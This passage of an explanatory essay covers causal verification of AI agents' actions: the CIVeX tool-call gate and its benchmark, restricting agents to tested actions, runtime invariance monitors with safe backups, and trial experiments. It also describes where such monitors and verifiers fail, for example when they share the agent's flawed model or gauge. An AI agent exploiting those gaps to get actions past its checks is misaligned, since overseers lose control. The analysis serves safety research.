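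A controller can perform badly even when the model it relies on fits held-out data well. Wang and colleagues' survey of world-model safety describes a 2020 experiment by Lambert and colleagues on a learned model of a cart that balances a pole. An optimiser altered the model's last layer to make the controller perform worse, with a penalty for any loss of fit to held-out data. The controller became much worse without much loss of fit.

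Even for actions they have tried many times, engineers usually can't establish a distance as small as 0.00001 statistically. Two normal distributions with variance 1 are that far apart when their means differ by 0.000025. An engineer would need about 1.6 billion independent readings at a single setting to get the standard error of the average down to that difference. Figures this small have to come from engineering knowledge, for instance when a mechanism is digital logic that either works or fails. For a mechanism fitted to noisy data, a margin on the outcome, like the half degree above, is easier to defend.

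### A gate for the tool calls of language agents

*CIVeX* (Rovai, 2026) applies causal verification to language-model agents, which act through tool calls such as deleting data or restarting a service. Existing safeguards check that a call has the right format and that policy permits it. CIVeX checks whether the call would have the effect inferred from the logs. It treats the call as an intervention in a causal graph committed to in advance, and returns one of four verdicts.

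- EXECUTE: the graph and the logs determine the effect, the lower confidence limit on the benefit reaches a threshold, and the cost is acceptable.
- REJECT: the graph and the logs determine the effect, but the lower limit falls short or the cost is too high.
- EXPERIMENT: a hidden common cause prevents the logs from determining the effect, but the action is cheap and reversible.
- ABSTAIN: the logs do not determine the effect, and the action is expensive or irreversible.

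In Rovai's example, an agent wants to add an index to a database table to speed up queries. The graph contains two common causes, query volume and write volume, and the logs record both. A regression that includes them estimates that the index saves 3.10 milliseconds, with a lower limit of 2.85. CIVeX executes the call and issues a certificate that lists the graph, the assumptions, the argument that the logs determine the effect, the estimate, and a fingerprint of the data. If the graph also contained a hidden common cause, CIVeX would return the verdict EXPERIMENT.

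Rovai proves that CIVeX executes a harmful action with probability at most α, the error level of the confidence limit. The proof assumes that the graph is correct, the logs contain both choices in every situation, the confidence limit is valid, and one action does not affect the outcome of another. CIVeX executes an action only when the lower confidence limit on its effect is at least zero, so an executed action can be harmful only if its true effect lies below the limit, which happens with probability at most α. If the engineers propose several graphs, CIVeX uses the lowest limit among them, and the bound still holds if one of the graphs is correct.

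The abstract describes this as a bound per executed action, but the proposition bounds the chance that an action is both harmful and executed. That can be much lower than the chance that an executed action is harmful. Suppose an agent proposes 990 slightly harmful actions and 10 very useful ones, with α at 5 per cent. CIVeX could execute about 50 of the harmful actions and all 10 useful ones, so five sixths of the executed actions would be harmful. The certificate also concerns the average effect. An action that usually saves a few milliseconds but destroys the table once in 10,000 times could pass, so a specification about rare disasters would need a different calculation.

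Rovai tested CIVeX on his own benchmark of 1,890 simulated cases from six kinds of workflow. In 840 of them, he made a hidden common cause strong enough to reverse the apparent effect of the action. The table gives the results for these cases. The two language models' scores come from five of the seven runs.

| Verifier | Harmful actions executed, as a share of all cases | Average score |
|---|---|---|
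| An oracle that knows the true effects | 0% | 2.76 |
| CIVeX | 0% | 2.23 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, with the graph and worked examples | 1.0% | 1.82 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, with the same | 0% | 1.65 |
| Refusing every action | 0% | 0.99 |
| A policy filter that ignores the graph | 28.3% | −0.27 |

The last filter matched the oracle when confounding was moderate, so its failure comes from the change in the hidden cause. CIVeX executed no harmful action in either setting. Rovai calculates that zero errors in 1,890 cases is compatible with an error rate of up to 0.16 per cent per case. If the seven runs are treated as the independent units, the limit rises to 43 per cent. He recommends this more cautious figure for generalising beyond the benchmark. On a partly simulated medical data set, CIVeX executed 10 harmful actions in 7,470 cases.

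CIVeX's advantage under strong confounding depends entirely on its EXPERIMENT verdict. When Rovai replaced that verdict with ABSTAIN, CIVeX scored 0.99, the same as refusing everything. Experiments in the benchmark always succeed and yield perfectly randomised data, which few companies could obtain for a live database.

The most serious dependence is on the graph. Rovai tested errors in the graph by marking some recorded common causes as hidden. CIVeX still executed no harmful actions, although its share of correct executions fell from 32.4 to 17.9 per cent. This error makes the verifier more cautious. The test does not include the dangerous error, which is to omit a hidden cause that exists. Suppose an agent proposes to cut the tank's cooling by one unit, and the committed graph omits the load. With 10,000 of the operators' records, the regression estimates that the cut lowers the temperature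 by 0.5 degrees, with a lower limit of 0.48. The rule would execute the cut almost every time, and the tank would become a degree hotter.

Rovai acknowledges this and calls the graph the part of the system that everyone has to trust. He suggests that experts draw it, that engineers test it against experiments they did not use to build it, and that a signed register track its versions. These steps would catch many mistakes. The assumption that actions do not affect one another is also hard to meet, since an agent that makes many calls to the same system can open several valves in turn, each with its own certificate.

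### Safe operating conditions as a causal model

*Structural Causal World Models for Safety Assurance of AI-based Autonomy* (Zou, Stefanakos, Shahbeigi Roudposhti and colleagues, 2026) uses SCMs at an earlier stage, when engineers decide what a system must be able to do. Its models describe the conditions, in the environment and within the system itself, under which the system can operate safely. They combine logical constraints, probabilities and causal links in a form that a machine can check. The paper illustrates the method with autonomous driving, using it to trace hazards to their causes and derive safety requirements, and proposes it as a basis for verification and run-time monitoring.

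Zou explains the motive for a shared causal model in the blog post on vehicles and poor visibility. Perception software, planners, simulators, run-time monitors and safety cases may each describe the same operating limits differently, and the assumptions that matter for safety often sit outside the world model. A shared causal model would put them in one place.

An example with invented numbers shows how an engineer derives a requirement from a causal model. A car travelling at 20 metres a second reacts in half a second and brakes at 8 metres per second squared, so it stops in 10 + 25 = 35 metres. Fog reduces the distance at which its sensors detect an obstacle to 25 metres. The engineer follows the model's arrow from visibility to detection distance, requires the stopping distance to stay below the detection distance, and finds that the car must slow to about 16.4 metres a second.

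That calculation keeps the braking mechanism fixed while visibility changes. This is reasonable for fog but wrong for heavy rain, which also makes the road slippery. If rain cuts braking deceleration to 4 metres per second squared, the safe speed falls to about 12.3 metres per second. Rain is a fat-handed change, and the model handles it correctly only if it includes rain as a cause of both visibility and grip.

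Roads are also hard to model with an SCM because its list of variables is fixed, while cars and pedestrians come and go. *Extending Structural Causal Models for Autonomous Embodied Systems* (2024) extends SCMs in several ways for such settings. It proves that an SCM can represent a set with changing members while the SCM's mechanisms stay, in a certain sense, the same over time. Neither paper removes the need to establish that the mechanisms stay the same when the car does something new.

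### Keeping the agent within tested actions

The most dependable remedy is to restrict the agent to interventions that engineers have tried. In the saturating tank, a mechanical stop could keep the cooling at or below 4. The temperature equation is then correct for every action available to the controller, and a risk of 0.135 per cent requires 2D − 4 = 0, so the tank can carry a load of 2. The false certificate gave a load of 4 at the same risk, but the tank could never have carried that load at that risk.

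The restriction has to cover combinations of settings as well as single settings, and also the means by which the agent acts. For example, a stop on the valve doesn't limit the heat from the controller's computer. Restrictions are also easier to state for a valve than for an agent that writes messages, since almost every message is new in some respect. Engineers have to decide which differences between messages matter, and that decision is an assumption about invariance.

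*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) describes a robot that learns to deliver packages in a warehouse, mostly along the main corridor. It finds a shortcut with a high predicted reward, and its world model predicts that the route is safe because the robot met no forklift on its few trips there. Delgrange wants the verifier to mark the shortcut as uncertified until the robot has more data about it. He also proposes to build on safe policy improvement, in which an agent keeps all the world models consistent with its data and adopts a new policy only if it passes under every one. In the two-valve example, this rule would forbid opening both valves, provided the linked model is among the candidates. The paper is a research agenda without experiments, and Delgrange notes that existing versions of the method need a lot of data and do not scale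 to general settings.

### Allowing a range where knowledge runs out

A verifier can also keep an untested action in the model and treat its effect as unknown. Dalrymple and colleagues call this nondeterminism, because the model assigns no probabilities to the possible behaviours, and they recommend it for people and other highly complex systems. For the tank, the engineers can use the ranges derived from the limit on the slope. The table gives the highest load at which the verifier would certify a risk of 0.135 per cent.

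| Cooling | Assumed effect on the temperature | Highest certified load | True risk at that load |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | a fall of 8 degrees | 4 | 84% |
| 8 | a fall of between 4 and 8 degrees | 2 | 0.135% |
| 8 | a fall of between 0 and 8 degrees | 0 | practically zero |
| 4 | a fall of 4 degrees, as tested | 2 | 0.135% |

With either range, a cooling of 8 permits no more load than a cooling of 4. The verifier would therefore choose 4, the tested setting, which is sensible because the extra cooling has no proven benefit.

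Dalrymple and colleagues mainly have human behaviour in mind. A proof that already covered aggressive driving would still hold if drivers became more aggressive around autonomous cars. But it is hard to choose which behaviours the proof should cover. No plan for driving on a public road can pass if they include a driver deliberately ramming the car, but leaving that out means the proof assumes nobody will do it. The number of combinations to check also grows quickly, since ten possible behaviours for each of five drivers make 100,000.

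### Checking invariance while the agent runs

Modularity implies that the temperature equation should fit as well under the agent as it did under the operators. A monitor can treat the agent's deployment as a new environment and check that T − 2D + A keeps a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Dalrymple and colleagues propose monitoring of this kind, together with a trustworthy backup that takes the system to a safe state when the world model appears to be wrong. Switching a system off is not always safe, as with a car in traffic. For their driving example, they suggest a backup with a narrower specification and a world model that assumes less about the surroundings.

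A monitor can only detect a broken mechanism after the agent has acted. If the controller goes straight to a load of 4 and a cooling of 8, the first reading is likely to both trigger the alarm and be a violation. If it moves gradually, first to a load of 2.5 and a cooling of 5, the model predicts a mean of 0 and the true mean is 1. An alarm that averages 20 independent readings, and sounds when the average is more than three standard errors too high, detects this fault with a probability of 93 per cent. By the time those readings have been taken, there is a 37 per cent chance that at least one has exceeded 3. If the controller instead raises the cooling first and leaves the load at 2, the monitor has the same one-degree gap to detect, and the tank gets no hotter than at the tested setting.

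Wang and colleagues warn that even a verified filter on actions can fail when its assumptions about the state or timing do not hold. For example, a monitor that reads the same faulty gauge as the controller will not detect the fault. They add that a model used to evaluate an agent should be sufficiently independent of that agent. If the planner and the verifier both use the old temperature equation, its error leads the planner to propose a cooling of 8 and the verifier to approve it.

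Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest certifying the agent for a limited period, after which it must pass verification again or stop. Ten steps add 0.002 to the error bound, so ten consecutive ten-step certificates add 0.02, the same as one certificate of 100 steps. Shorter periods therefore do not lower the total by themselves, but they make verification easier and create regular occasions to stop the agent if the monitor has found something.

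### Trying the action first

An experiment can bring an untested action inside the tested range. The engineers can set the cooling to 8 while the load stays at 2. The old equation predicts a mean of −4 and the true mean is 0, so they can tell the two apart from the average of four independent readings, with an error rate of about 0.003 per cent. If the extra cooling does not heat the tank, the trial is no riskier than normal operation at a cooling of 4. To apply the result at a load of 4, the engineers must still assume that the effect of cooling does not depend on the load.

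The trial can do harm if it breaks something. At the plant where high pressure bursts a pipe, the tank's mean temperature would also be 0 during the trial, because each of the 8 units of cooling now removes half a degree. When the engineers return to a cooling of 4, which was safe before the trial, the mean is 2 and the chance of exceeding 3 is 16 per cent. CIVeX permits experiments only on reversible actions, but someone has to know in advance which actions are reversible, and nobody at this plant knew that the pipe could burst.

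Experiments on a copy avoid this danger, but their usefulness depends on how closely the copy matches the original. They are practical for tanks, software and many machines, but for an agent that could influence an election or release a new organism, a realistic trial may be as dangerous as deployment.

### Whether the proof only moves the problem

Critics can object that such a proof settles the easy part. Once the model is right, the calculation for the tank takes a few lines. The hard part is showing that the model is right for actions nobody has taken. The world may also be too complex to model accurately enough.

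Dalrymple and colleagues give three replies. First, a world model can include its own uncertainty, so the guarantee weakens where knowledge is poor. Second, the worst scenarios involve an AI system that carries out complicated plans reliably, which suggests that sufficiently accurate models are possible. Third, every approach to safety depends on beliefs about the world that could be false, and a world model at least makes those beliefs explicit.

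The reply about uncertainty holds only for uncertainty that somebody has described. A range for the effect of cooling protects the verifier against saturation, but it does not cover a radio signal that no variable in the model can represent. The argument from reliable plans is weaker than it seems, because an agent may have an accurate model that no verifier can read, and it can do a good deal of damage without an accurate model, such as bursting a pipe by applying too much pressure.

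Every approach rests on assumptions, but the assumptions differ. A trial on the real tank includes the saturation, the weak pipe and every stray coupling, whether or not anybody knows of them. It leaves open only what happens at other settings and times. A model includes only what somebody has put into it, but it can cover millions of settings that nobody could try. Engineers therefore need both, and Dalrymple and colleagues likewise describe the approaches as a portfolio.

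Making assumptions explicit lets reviewers challenge them. A reviewer who reads that each unit of cooling lowers the temperature by one degree, up to a cooling of 8, can ask for the highest setting on record. If it is about 4, the assumption is untested above that. The same assumption inside a neural network would be very hard to find. Dalrymple and colleagues compare this with other safety-critical industries, where developers must state the premises of their risk calculations and regulators can challenge them. The benefit is limited to the variables the model includes. In an SCM with 20 variables, a reviewer can check every missing arrow among the 190 pairs, but nothing in the model shows whether a twenty-first variable has been left out.

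Verifying the policy alone would avoid the need for a world model. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that a network could be translated into a readable program, which could then be verified. They suspect that a readable world model will often be easier to obtain than such a program, just as the rules of chess are simpler than a program that plays it well. A proof about the program's commands also can't establish anything about the temperature without an equation for the tank.

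The accuracy of a model matters even more when the model is reused. Dalrymple and colleagues expect that specifications and verification tools, once built, will serve many AI systems and so cost less for each. But Stanford Law School's *World Models and the Validity of the Learned Environment* (2026) points out that an error in a reused model spreads to every system trained in it and every certificate that depends on it. The post therefore asks deployers to establish that the learned environment is valid for its intended use before anyone trusts the system, and would also require the system to behave safely in conditions that the environment omitted or got wrong. In the tank example, a company with 50 plants should not count 50 certificates based on the same temperature equation as 50 separate pieces of evidence.
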